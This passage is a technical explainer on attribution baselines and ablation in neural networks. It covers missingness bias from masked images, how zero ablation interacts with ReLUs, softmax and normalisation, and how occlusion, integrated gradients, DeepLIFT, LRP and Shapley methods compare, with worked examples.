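Black and grey fills, by contrast, are kernel-consistent, and their scores accurately measure how the network responds to a patched image. It is a mistake to treat that as its response to an image with less content.

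### Retraining with masked inputs

If blanked images cause trouble because a network has never seen any, training on them may help. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half the patches removed from each image, an idea they took from ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ResNet-50 then kept its original predictions until far more patches had been removed, and its LIME explanations became distinguishable from random ones. Retraining changed little for ViT-S with dropped tokens.

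Retraining networks of this size takes a moderate amount of computing, about 20 hours on four graphics processors. ROAR's developers raised the more serious objection that the retrained network is a different model. Suppose a classifier recognises boats mainly by the water around them. If half of every training image is missing, the water will often be hidden, and the new network may learn to use the hull as well. Removing the water would then have little effect on it. A researcher who applied that score to the original classifier would miss its reliance on water, the weakness they were looking for.

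The objection no longer applies if the developers deploy the retrained network, since the explanation then describes the model people rely on. But retraining may not remove every effect of the mask. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that the ResNet-50 trained with grey patches still used the shape of the mask for some classes, such as sunglasses.

Sridhar and colleagues propose an alternative that requires less computation: they leave the network unchanged and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, fits a linear layer to recover the network's prediction for the intact image from its class scores for the blanked one. They recommend a separate correction for each fraction of the input that is missing. The "with" and "without" outputs then pass through different corrections, so the attribution score is not kernel-consistent. If both outputs pass through the same correction, its bias cancels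 in the subtraction, and only its weights can change the attribution score.

### Measurements on recent models

Sridhar and colleagues also recently measured missingness bias in medical images. They compare how often a network predicts each class on intact and on blanked images, using the relative entropy between the two sets of frequencies. If a network labels half of the intact scans "healthy" but 90% of the blanked ones, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Equal frequencies give zero. The measure can therefore miss errors that cancel, such as when blanking changes equal numbers of predictions from "healthy" to "tumour" and from "tumour" to "healthy".

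They tested a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with black patches on brain scans, chest X-rays and images of breast tissue. In the brain scans, blanking regions outside the tumour pushed the predictions towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible, so using a transformer doesn't make black patches safe. Retraining cut the bias to 0.0007 on the brain scans, 0.027 on the X-rays and 0.022 on the breast tissue, and MCal often did as well or better across their medical datasets.

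ViT-B/16 itself dates from 2020. A brief search found no measurements from 2025 or 2026 on the newest general-purpose vision models, and Sridhar and colleagues write that nobody knows how the bias varies with a model's architecture and the variety in its data. The ResNet-50 results may not carry over to newer networks, particularly as many of them are trained on masked images.

Researchers still blank out image regions. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) uses soft-edged black masks over about a third of each picture to compare people with models that describe images in words. If a mask changes a model's description more than a person's, the model may depend more on the hidden region, or it may be reacting to the mask itself.

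Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, drop one of an image's 196 tokens at a time instead of filling in the region. They score each token by how much the network's confidence in the correct class falls without it. They describe dropping a token as true absence, but a standard vision transformer trains on complete sets of tokens, so an incomplete set is also new to it. The retraining experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests that this unfamiliarity matters little.

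Another precaution is to compare masking the chosen regions with masking random ones. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) reports such a test, in which each mask covered 12.5% of the image. Masking the regions that seemed important for the task reduced accuracy more than masking random regions in all but one combination of network and dataset. The comparison helps because both masks introduce artificial patches. But it is fair only if the patches form similar patterns, since scattered black squares harmed ResNet-50 more than masking its most salient regions did. A better control would place a mask of the same shape elsewhere in the image.

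## Activations, products, softmax and normalisation

Setting a parent to zero removes exactly its own term from a weighted sum, whatever values the other parents have. Most networks then apply an activation function, and many also multiply values together, average them with input-dependent weights, or rescale a whole list of numbers at once. The zero baseline is exact up to the first operation that is not a sum, and after that a parent's score depends on the other parents.

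### Two ReLU units

Take two small calculations that use a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The table shows their outputs when both parents are 1 and when one or both are set to zero. It includes the plain sum for comparison.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
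| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either parent of A lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each parent scores 1. These scores total 2, but setting both parents to zero lowers the output by only 1. Removing either parent of B changes nothing, so each scores 0, even though the two together account for an output of 1. The separate scores add up to the joint effect only for the plain sum.

Zero ablation still matches structural deletion, so the "without" values are still correct. With x₁ at zero, the ReLU receives the same sum as it would if the connection were cut. But the score no longer measures the contribution of one parent alone.

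Two parents interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In A, x₁ adds 1 to the output if x₂ is 1 and nothing if x₂ is 0. Writing f for the output, we can measure the interaction as

f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) − f(1, 0) + f(0, 0)

This is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for the sum. It also equals the total of the two separate scores minus the parents' joint effect. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) applies the same idea to statistical models. If two variables do not interact, the model's average response to the pair is the sum of two functions, one for each variable.

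B also saturates. One parent is enough to bring it to its maximum, so the second cannot raise it further. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses this unit to show that changing one input at a time can underestimate the importance of inputs whose contribution has saturated.

Their other example has a single input, x, and a bias of −10. If x is 12, ReLU(x − 10) is 2. Setting x to zero removes 12 from the sum but only 2 from the output, because the other 10 offset the bias. If x is 9, the output is 0 with or without x, so x's score is 0.

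The same two patterns appear in research on language models. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call them AND and OR gates, and call a plain sum an ADDER gate. They study circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. Most methods start with the intact model and remove parts to see what changes. Chen and colleagues show that this finds every input of an AND or ADDER gate but can miss inputs of an OR gate.

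Restoring inputs from zero, instead of removing them, detects the inputs of OR gates but can miss those of AND gates. In the table, if both parents start at zero, restoring x₁ raises B from 0 to 1 but leaves A at 0. Chen and colleagues therefore run both procedures and classify each connection by which of them detects it.

The classification is less clear when the values are not just on or off. With both parents at 2, A is 3. Removing one parent lowers A by 2, while restoring one parent when both are at zero raises it by 1. Both procedures detect the parent, as they would for an ADDER gate, but the effects differ in size because the parents interact.

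### Neutral elements of other operations

A ReLU receives a single sum, so setting a parent to zero is still the right way to drop it from that sum. Other operations combine several values directly and have their own neutral elements.

| Operation | Neutral value | Effect of using zero instead |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | |
| Product or gate | 1 | The whole result becomes 0 |
| Maximum | −∞ | The result cannot fall below 0 |
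| Minimum | +∞ | The result cannot rise above 0 |
| Softmax | A logit of −∞ | The item keeps some weight |
| RMS normalisation | None | The other entries grow |

If the factors of a product are 3 and 4, setting either to zero lowers the product from 12 to 0, so each factor gets an attribution of 12.

Replacing a factor with 1 correctly gives the product's value without that factor, but it doesn't remove the interaction between factors. In 3 × 4 = 12, the factor 3 scores 12 − 4 = 8 and the factor 4 scores 12 − 3 = 9. These scores total 17, although replacing both factors with 1 lowers the product by only 11. The scores do add up on a logarithmic scale, because log 12 = log 3 + log 4 and the neutral value of 1 becomes log 1 = 0.

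A gate, a common kind of product in neural networks, multiplies a signal by a number, often between 0 and 1, to control how much of it gets through. Even the sign of a gate's score can depend on what removing the gate means. Suppose the signal is 5 and the gate is 0.2, so the output is 1. If removing the gate means letting the whole signal through, the output would be 5 and the gate's score is 1 − 5 = −4. If it means setting the gate to zero, the output would be 0 and the score is 1 − 0 = +1.

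Setting a value to zero can affect a maximum differently from removing it. The maximum of −2 and −5 is −2. Removing the −2 would lower the maximum to −5, but setting it to zero raises the maximum to 0. Zero works when every value is at least zero and at least one value remains, as when an image network takes the largest of several ReLU outputs. Even then, an important value can score 0 because of saturation. If two values tie for the largest, removing either one leaves the maximum unchanged.

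### Softmax and attention

Attention layers average over tokens with weights from softmax, which turns a list of numbers, called logits, into positive weights that add up to 1:

aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose three items each have a logit of 0, and their values are 3, 6 and 9. Softmax gives each item a weight of ⅓, so the output is 6. There are at least three ways to "zero out" the third item.

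| Edit to the third item | Weights | Output | Score of the third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 6 | |
| Set its logit to −∞ | ½, ½, 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Set its weight to 0 after the softmax | ⅓, ⅓, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Set its logit to 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 6 | 0 |

Setting the logit to −∞ gives the same result as leaving the item out of the list, since exp(−∞) is 0. The other two weights grow, as they do when a vision transformer drops a token. Zeroing the weight after the softmax removes one term from the final sum and leaves the other terms unchanged, so it is structural deletion for that sum. Changing the item's value from 9 to 0 has the same effect. Setting the logit to 0 changes nothing here because it was already 0.

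The first two edits measure different things. For an item with weight a and value v, zeroing the weight gives a score of av. Deleting the item before the softmax gives a(v − y)/(1 − a), where y is the original output, so the score depends on how far v is from the weighted average y. The second item's value of 6 equals that average, so it scores 2 by the first method and 0 by the second. The three items' scores total 6 with zeroing. With deletion they are −1.5, 0 and 1.5, which total 0.

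Zeroing a negative logit can increase the weight of the item that a researcher meant to remove. If the third logit is −2, the third item has a weight of about 0.06 and the output is about 4.8. Changing the logit to 0 raises the weight to ⅓ and the output to 6, whereas deleting the item lowers the output to 4.5.

Multiplying a logit by zero leaves the item with some weight, while adding the logarithm of zero, which is −∞, removes it. *AtMan* (2023), which explains transformers by turning down their attention scores, discusses both options. The additive version seemed more natural in principle, but it did not perform best when combined with the method's rule for suppressing similar tokens together.

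A token made entirely of zeros has an effect too. In an attention layer, each logit is the product of a "query" from the token receiving information and a "key" from the token supplying it, so a zero key gives a logit of 0. Gong (2026), in *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens*, points out that adding a token with a zero key and a zero value adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator and shrinks every other weight. In the example, the first two items average 4.5, and adding a third with a logit and value of 0 lowers the average to 3.

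Gong proposes a layer in which zero would be neutral. It multiplies each token's exponential by

p = ‖h‖² / (τ + ‖h‖²)

where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector that represents the token and τ is a positive constant. A zero vector has p = 0, so it disappears from the denominator, while a long vector has p close to 1 and behaves almost normally. Gong fitted two versions to a pretrained model for tabular data without further training, and average error rose by 0.088% and 0.177%. Changing attention alone is not enough, however, because a bias in another layer can turn the zero vector into something else.

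The choice of edit matters more when the item's weight is larger. Deleting an item with weight a multiplies every other weight by 1/(1 − a), which is about 1.05 for a weight of 0.05 and 1.43 for a weight of 0.3. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried both edits on a network that controls a simulated robot, editing the first and last of the 50 tokens that represent its planned actions. Without any edit, the robot succeeded in 45.2% of 250 trials. Deleting the tokens before the softmax raised this by 3.2 percentage points and zeroing their values raised it by 2.8, but the confidence intervals for both changes included zero.

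This is a weak test of the difference between the edits, because the two tokens received only 5.4% of the attention that went to action tokens. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work on several language models in which most attention heads (the separate attention calculations that run side by side in a layer) gave the first token more than 30% of the attention on average. Deleting such a token would change the other weights far more.

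### Normalisation

Normalisation layers keep the numbers inside a network on a similar scale. Root-mean-square normalisation, or RMSNorm, divides each entry of a list by the square root of the mean of the squared entries. A learned scale usually follows. For the list (3, 4), the mean square is (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5 and its square root is 3.54, so the result before any learned scale is (0.85, 1.13).

If we remove the first entry by setting it to zero, the mean square falls to 8 and its root to 2.83. This rescales the second entry, whose normalised value rises from 1.13 to 1.41 even though its input value is still 4.

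No other constant is neutral either. Without the first entry, the list would contain only 4, which would normalise to 4/4 = 1. For the 4 in the two-entry list to normalise to 1, the first entry would have to be 4 or −4. If the second entry were 7, the first would have to be 7 or −7. In a longer list, the square of the replacement would have to equal the mean square of the remaining entries. A suitable replacement therefore depends on the other parents, and a score that used one would not be kernel-consistent.

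One entry has little effect in a long list. If 100 entries have the same size, setting one to zero makes the others only about 0.5% larger. But researchers often remove a component that contributes to every entry. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. A final normalisation rescales this total before a linear layer turns it into logits for the possible next tokens.

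Suppose the correct next token has a logit of 10, one component contributes 0.5 of it, and there are no biases. If removing the component makes the other contributions 2% larger, the new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 rather than 0.5. If they grow by 6%, the logit rises to 10.07, so the component seems to have harmed the prediction even though it helped.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They removed one attention head on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most to the correct answer. The remaining contributions grew on 100% of these tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with replacements from other text. They chose this head because it shows the effect well, so the percentages are not typical of the model.

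A common workaround is to hold the scale fixed. LayerNorm, the normalisation in many language models, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) treats the standard deviation as a constant, which makes the layer linear, so each component's contribution is separate again. Unlike the fixed values in batch normalisation, this constant is computed from the input under study.

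In the example, freezing the scale at 3.54 leaves the second entry at 1.13 when the first becomes zero. But 3.54 was calculated partly from the 3 that we removed, so the "without" value still depends on the missing parent, and the score fails Covert and colleagues' condition for complete removal. The score also isn't kernel-consistent, because the original layer would have recalculated the scale.

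In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the frozen-scale estimate for each attention head in GPT-2 Small with the true effect of subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recalculating the normalisation. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect.

They then replaced the changing scale in every LayerNorm with a constant, one layer at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement. The error fell to zero because the final steps were now linear. On filtered text, the four GPT-2 models they converted predicted only slightly worse than before. But on unfiltered text, the largest converted model was so overconfident about a few sequences that its average loss rose from 2.4 to 130. Baroni and colleagues advise caution when using a converted model as a stand-in for the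 original.

Freezing the scale also gives credit to components that only lengthen the residual stream. Suppose two components each contribute (1.5, 2) to a total of (3, 4). Removing one halves the total, but the normalised result is still (0.85, 1.13), so each component scores 0. With a frozen scale, each would get half the credit. *READ* (2026), a method for explaining video models, supports the scores of 0, arguing that a token should get no credit if it only rescales the stream. That is right for removing one component, but the pair behaves like B. Either component alone produces the same result, and removing both leaves nothing to normalise.

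Some methods for vision transformers also freeze the softmax weights. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the result as an explanation of the network given the attention pattern it produced. These scores include what a token contributes through its value, but not how it changes the attention given to other tokens.

### Networks without biases

One way to give zero a clearer role is to build the network around it. Consider a network with only linear layers and ReLUs, and no biases. If its inputs are all zero, every weighted sum is zero, every ReLU outputs zero and so does the whole network. Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies each sum by the same number, and a ReLU preserves that factor because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). For an input x and any α of at least zero, the network F therefore satisfies

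F(αx) = αF(x)

Unit A above breaks this rule. It outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 but 3 when both are 2, because its bias of −1 stays the same.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, build such networks by removing the bias from every layer of an ordinary design and then training the network. The method also works with average pooling, which takes the mean of a region, and max-pooling, which takes its largest value, because both scale with their inputs. The table compares three image classifiers with their bias-free versions. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-ranked classes.

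| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% |

The loss of accuracy is small, though for the ResNet-50 variant the share of images without a correct label in the top five rises from 7.4% to 8.9%. When Hesse and colleagues reduced the contrast of the images, the bias-free AlexNet also kept its accuracy, while the ordinary version lost a lot. In the bias-free network, multiplying an image by a positive number multiplies every class score by the same factor, so the highest-scoring class stays the same.

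Their main result is that gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give identical scores in a bias-free network. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if an input became zero. Integrated gradients instead uses the average gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input. In a bias-free network, shrinking the input shrinks the output in proportion, so the gradient is the same all along the path from zero. The average therefore equals the gradient at the input, and integrated gradients needs only one gradient calculation.

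Hesse and colleagues confirmed this on ImageNet, where the average relative difference between the methods was 79% to 98% for the ordinary networks and at most 1.2% for the bias-free ones. They attribute the remaining difference to the numerical approximation of integrated gradients.

Lee and Chang (2021) note in *Attribution Mask* that, for any one input to such a network, each ReLU either passes its sum on or blocks it, and max-pooling selects one of its inputs. The whole network is then equivalent to a single matrix multiplied by the input, with no bias term, so the products of the matrix entries and the input values add up to the output. But the matrix depends on the input, and ablating a parent can change it.

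The minimum of two numbers is a simple example, because a network can compute it without biases as

min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

If x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1 and the matrix is (0, 1). Gradient times input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline both give x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. But setting either input to zero lowers the minimum to 0, so each input scores 1 under zero ablation. Removing the biases makes the first two methods agree, but the inputs still interact. Shrikumar and colleagues discuss the same function and warn that giving all the credit to the smaller input can hide that both inputs matter.

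Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their result requires activation and pooling functions that scale with their inputs, which rules out the logistic function, for example. They add that a bias helps a network fit its data, as an intercept helps a straight line, and that a network that must output zero for a zero input may be unsuitable for some tasks. They cannot guarantee that every network will remain accurate, so they recommend testing this before adopting the method.

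They also warn that a zero baseline generally gives low scores to features with values near zero, which can be misleading. The input encoding matters more when the biases are removed, because the first layer can no longer compensate for a shift in its inputs. Choosing which pixel value to encode as zero before training therefore also sets the baseline for every later explanation.

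## How attribution methods use a zero baseline

Many attribution methods compare a network's output for an input with its output for a reference input, usually all zeros. Some let the user choose another reference, while others have zero built into their formulas, so a user may not realise that there is a baseline. On a linear layer, these methods can all return Wᵢxᵢ, the same score as zero ablation. Their scores begin to differ when the network contains activation functions or products.

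### Six methods

In the formulas below, f is the output to explain, x is the input and r is the baseline. The entries for input i are xᵢ and rᵢ.

Occlusion replaces one input with its baseline value, runs the network again and subtracts:

f(x) − f(x with rᵢ in place of xᵢ)

This ordinary form of attribution compares the output with and without each input, so it needs a separate run for each one. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) notes that such methods can take hours on a single image.

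Gradient times input needs only one pass forward and one backward for all the inputs together:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The formula has no r, but its baseline is implicitly zero because the product estimates how much the output would fall if xᵢ became zero.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

(xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(r + α(x − r)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the way along the line. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(r), a property called completeness.

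DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on both x and r and records every unit's value each time. It then works backwards from the output. At a linear layer it uses the weights, and at an activation function g it uses the slope between the two recorded points:

(g(z) − g(z₀)) / (z − z₀)

A unit's weighted sum is z for the input and z₀ for the baseline. For each path from input i to the output, the method multiplies the weights and slopes along it. The sum of these products is the multiplier mᵢ, and input i's score is mᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where rᵢ is its baseline value.

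Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the value of the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. If a child has relevance R, its parent i receives

R · Wᵢxᵢ / (z + ε · sign(z))

where z is the child's weighted sum, including the bias, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. A parent with several children adds up its shares from all of them. This is the ε-rule, one of several in use.

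Baseline Shapley starts with every input at its baseline and restores the inputs one at a time. The score of input i is the change in the output when xᵢ replaces rᵢ, averaged over every possible order:

Σ_S |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [f(S and i restored) − f(S restored)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S ranges over every group of inputs that does not contain i, and |S| is the size of the group. Each bracket is a with-and-without score for i, taken while some of the other inputs are at their baselines. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ combinations, so it is practical only when n is small.

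### Agreement on a linear layer

For a linear layer, occlusion returns Wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). The gradient is Wᵢ everywhere, so gradient times input returns Wᵢxᵢ and integrated gradients returns Wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). DeepLIFT also returns Wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), because its multiplier is Wᵢ when there are no activation functions between the input and the output. In Baseline Shapley, adding input i changes the output by Wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) whichever other inputs are present, so the average change is also Wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). With r = 0, all five methods return Wᵢxᵢ.

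The table shows the methods applied to the child y = 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₂ at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, using either zeros or the averages (x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0) as the baseline.

| Method | Where the baseline enters | Scores with zeros | Scores with averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | It replaces one input | 8, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Gradient times input | Zero is implicit | 8, 3 | 8, 3 |
| Integrated gradients | The line starts there | 8, 3 | 2, 3 |
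| DeepLIFT | A second run uses it | 8, 3 | 2, 3 |
| LRP, ε-rule | Zero is implicit | 8, 3 | 8, 3 |
| Baseline Shapley | It replaces groups of inputs | 8, 3 | 2, 3 |

Gradient times input and LRP can't answer a question about the averages unless someone first centres the data, which moves the zero.

The gradient alone measures sensitivity rather than contribution. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts someone's capital as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, from investments of $100,000 and $1,000. The second investment has the larger gradient, so the next dollar should go there. But multiplying each gradient by its input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the forecast comes from the first investment.

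### How LRP can depart from the others

LRP returns 8 and 3 in the table because its denominator includes the bias. It assigns 8/12 of the child's value of 12 to x₁ and 3/12 to x₂, which leaves 1 for the bias. Ancona and colleagues use this form in their proofs.

Another form leaves the bias out of the denominator, so that the parents' shares add up to the whole output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of the ε-rule. The terms add up to 11, so x₁ now receives 12 · 8/11, or about 8.7, and x₂ receives about 3.3. The rule divides the bias between them in proportion to their terms.

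A bias of larger magnitude can reverse the signs of the attributions. If the bias were −13 instead of 1, the child would be −2, and x₁ would receive −2 · 8/11, or about −1.5. The negative value suggests that x₁ lowers the child, but setting x₁ to zero would lower the child from −2 to −10. If the denominator includes the bias, x₁ still receives −2 · 8/(−2) = 8.

The small number ε causes a different error when the weighted sum is close to zero. If the bias is −10.99, the child is 0.01. With ε also equal to 0.01, x₁ receives 0.01 · 8/0.02 = 4, half of its term. If the child is exactly 0, there is no relevance to divide, so both parents score 0 even though their terms are still 8 and 3.

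### The two ReLU units

The methods stop agreeing at the first activation function. The table gives the scores of x₁ and x₂ for the earlier AND unit, A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and OR unit, B = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), when both inputs are 1 and the baseline is zero.

| Method | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| LRP, with the bias in the denominator | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
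| LRP, without the bias | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Baseline Shapley | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Integrated gradients raises both inputs together from 0 to 1. The gradient of A is 0 for the first half of the line and 1 for the second, and the gradient of B is 1 and then 0, so both average 0.5. DeepLIFT computes the same number from the two endpoints. As A's weighted sum rises from −1 to 1, its ReLU rises from 0 to 1, a slope of 0.5. In Baseline Shapley, the input restored second adds the whole 1 in A, and the input restored first adds it in B. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.5 in both A and B.

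These three methods give scores that add up to the output's total change of 1, but the scores are the same for an AND gate and an OR gate. Occlusion gives the two gates different scores, but those scores don't add up to the total change.

Methods that satisfy completeness can also disagree. For the minimum of 3 and 1, integrated gradients assigns 0 to the first input and 1 to the second. Baseline Shapley assigns 0.5 to each, because the minimum stays at 0 until both inputs are present.

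### Early results on equivalence

Ancona and colleagues compared these methods, except Baseline Shapley, in 2017. They proved that DeepLIFT and LRP are equivalent to gradient times input with the slope at each activation function replaced by a different one. The ordinary gradient uses the slope at the unit's current sum. DeepLIFT uses the slope between z₀ and z, and LRP uses g(z)/z, the slope of the line from the origin to (z, g(z)).

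For an active ReLU, the gradient and g(z)/z are both 1, so LRP equals gradient times input in any network whose only activation functions are ReLUs. If a network has no biases and g(0) = 0, a baseline of zeros makes z₀ zero at every unit, so DeepLIFT equals LRP. A bias-free ReLU network meets both conditions, so all three methods give the same attributions, although occlusion can still give different ones. Hesse and colleagues later showed that integrated gradients also agrees with the three methods in such a network.

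LRP's slope, g(z)/z, becomes unstable near z = 0 when g(0) is not zero. The logistic function is about 0.5 at z = 0.01, so g(z)/z is about 50, whereas the function's true slope there is 0.25. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments, LRP assigned most of the credit to a few inputs and failed to give meaningful scores for networks that used the logistic function or softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU.

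They also proposed a test called Sensitivity-n. A method passes it if, for every group of n inputs, the group's scores add up to the fall in the output when those inputs are set to zero. Occlusion passes for n = 1 by definition. Integrated gradients passes when n is the total number of inputs. They concluded that all the methods pass for every n only if the model is linear, in which case they all give the same scores.

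In Unit A, for example, removing one input at a time requires scores of 1 and 1, but removing both requires scores that total 1, so no pair of scores meets both requirements. For occlusion alone, the condition is weaker than linearity. The function x₁² + x₂² is curved, but it also meets the condition because its inputs don't interact.

To see how far real networks fall short, the researchers zeroed random groups of input features and measured the correlation between each group's total score and the drop in the output. They used 100 groups of each size for each of 1,000 examples. Occlusion had the highest correlation for very small groups, but it declined steadily as the groups grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did better on large groups, usually with similar results. In a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was nearly perfect, which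 suggests that each word contributed almost independently.

They argue for a zero baseline because an input of all zeros is "somehow neutral to the output". For this input, a network without biases outputs exactly zero if its activation functions satisfy g(0) = 0, and they found that the output was often still close to zero in networks with biases. They call the choice of zero reasonable, although arbitrary.

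The argument concerns the output at the baseline, not what the baseline depicts. In the paper's experiments with handwritten digits, the background was −1 and the strokes were 1, so zero was a mid-grey matching neither. Ablating a pixel lightened it if it was background and darkened it if it was part of a stroke. The paper also points out that any baseline chosen from the possible inputs is ambiguous, because a real input can have that value.

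### References and differences inside the network

A baseline for the input also sets a reference value for every hidden unit, which is the unit's value when the network is run on the baseline. Some methods use these hidden-unit values directly.

*Shapley Explanation Networks*, by Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), builds Shapley values into the network. Each module takes only a few inputs, so it can calculate their Shapley values exactly, with zero as the reference, and pass them to the next layer. A module with two inputs needs four evaluations. An input of zero gets a Shapley value of zero, so the next layer also receives a zero in that position and can treat it as missing. A network with one such layer gives exact Shapley values for its output. In deeper networks, missing inputs still get a score of zero and the scores still account for the whole output, but they are not generally the Shapley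 values of the whole network.

DeltaTrace, a method for language models, compares two complete runs instead. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, explain a response that the model has already written, in these steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record how probable it makes the response, as a logarithm.
2. Replace all the words under study with the end-of-sequence token, the marker that normally ends a text, and run the model again with the same response.
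3. Work backwards through the network and, at each operation, express the difference in its output as a weighted sum of the differences in its inputs.
4. Multiply each word's resulting weights by the change in its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, and add up the products.

The method's scores add up to the measured difference between the two runs. At a linear layer, the bias cancels, leaving W times the change in the input. At an activation function, the method uses the slope between the two recorded points, as DeepLIFT does. The method's reference, r, is the embedding of the end-of-sequence token, which is generally not zero, so a linear layer that reads the embeddings directly would return W(x − r).

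DeltaTrace differs from DeepLIFT mainly in how it handles products. Ancona and colleagues noticed that DeepLIFT, as they formulated it, loses completeness for a function such as ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). If x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, both factors are 2 and the output is 4, while a baseline of zeros gives an output of 0. Their version of DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient at the product and gives each input a score of 4, for a total of 8. DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other factor over the two runs. Both changes are 2 and both averages are 1, so each input scores 2 and the total is 4, which equals the change in output.

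Completeness applies to the sum of all the words' scores. A single word's score is its share of the effect of replacing all the words, and replacing that word alone could have a very different effect.

### LRP and leave-one-out scores in transformers

You et al. tested whether LRP can substitute for leave-one-out scores in transformers. Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time, as occlusion does. LRP is faster because it needs only one backward pass, however long the text is.

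Two versions of LRP differ in how they handle attention layers, which multiply attention weights by values. AttnLRP divides the relevance equally between the weights and the values, and passes the weights' half back through the softmax. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values.

The equal division causes one kind of error, in which a factor's score depends on how the network groups the multiplications. For example, if a network computes the product of 2, 3 and 4 as (2 × 3) × 4 = 24, the rule gives 12 to the last factor and 6 to each of the others. If the network computes 2 × (3 × 4), the first factor gets 12 instead. Setting any factor to zero lowers the product to 0, so the leave-one-out score is 24 for all three factors in both networks. DeltaTrace's rule has the same weakness, and with a reference of zero it gives the same scores as the equal division.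 By contrast, Baseline Shapley gives 8 to each factor in both networks.

To look for this error in a trained model, You et al. built two small attention networks without a softmax. The networks shared weights and computed the same function, differing only in the order of their multiplications. They classified handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out scores, which were found by zeroing one pixel at a time. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so consistency across equivalent networks doesn't guarantee agreement with ablation.

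The softmax causes the other kind of error. When all the logits are equal, it gives every token the same positive weight, and LRP can spread relevance over tokens that contribute almost nothing. AttnLRP also uses a linear approximation of the softmax at the current logits, which can be inaccurate when a token is removed completely.

The researchers measured the combined effect in BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, on two film review datasets, SST and IMDB. They removed each token by masking it in the attention layers. The table gives the average correlation with these scores and the results of a second test, which removes many tokens in order of their scores. The gap is the result of removing the lowest-scoring tokens first minus the result of removing the highest-scoring first, so a larger gap is better.

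| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
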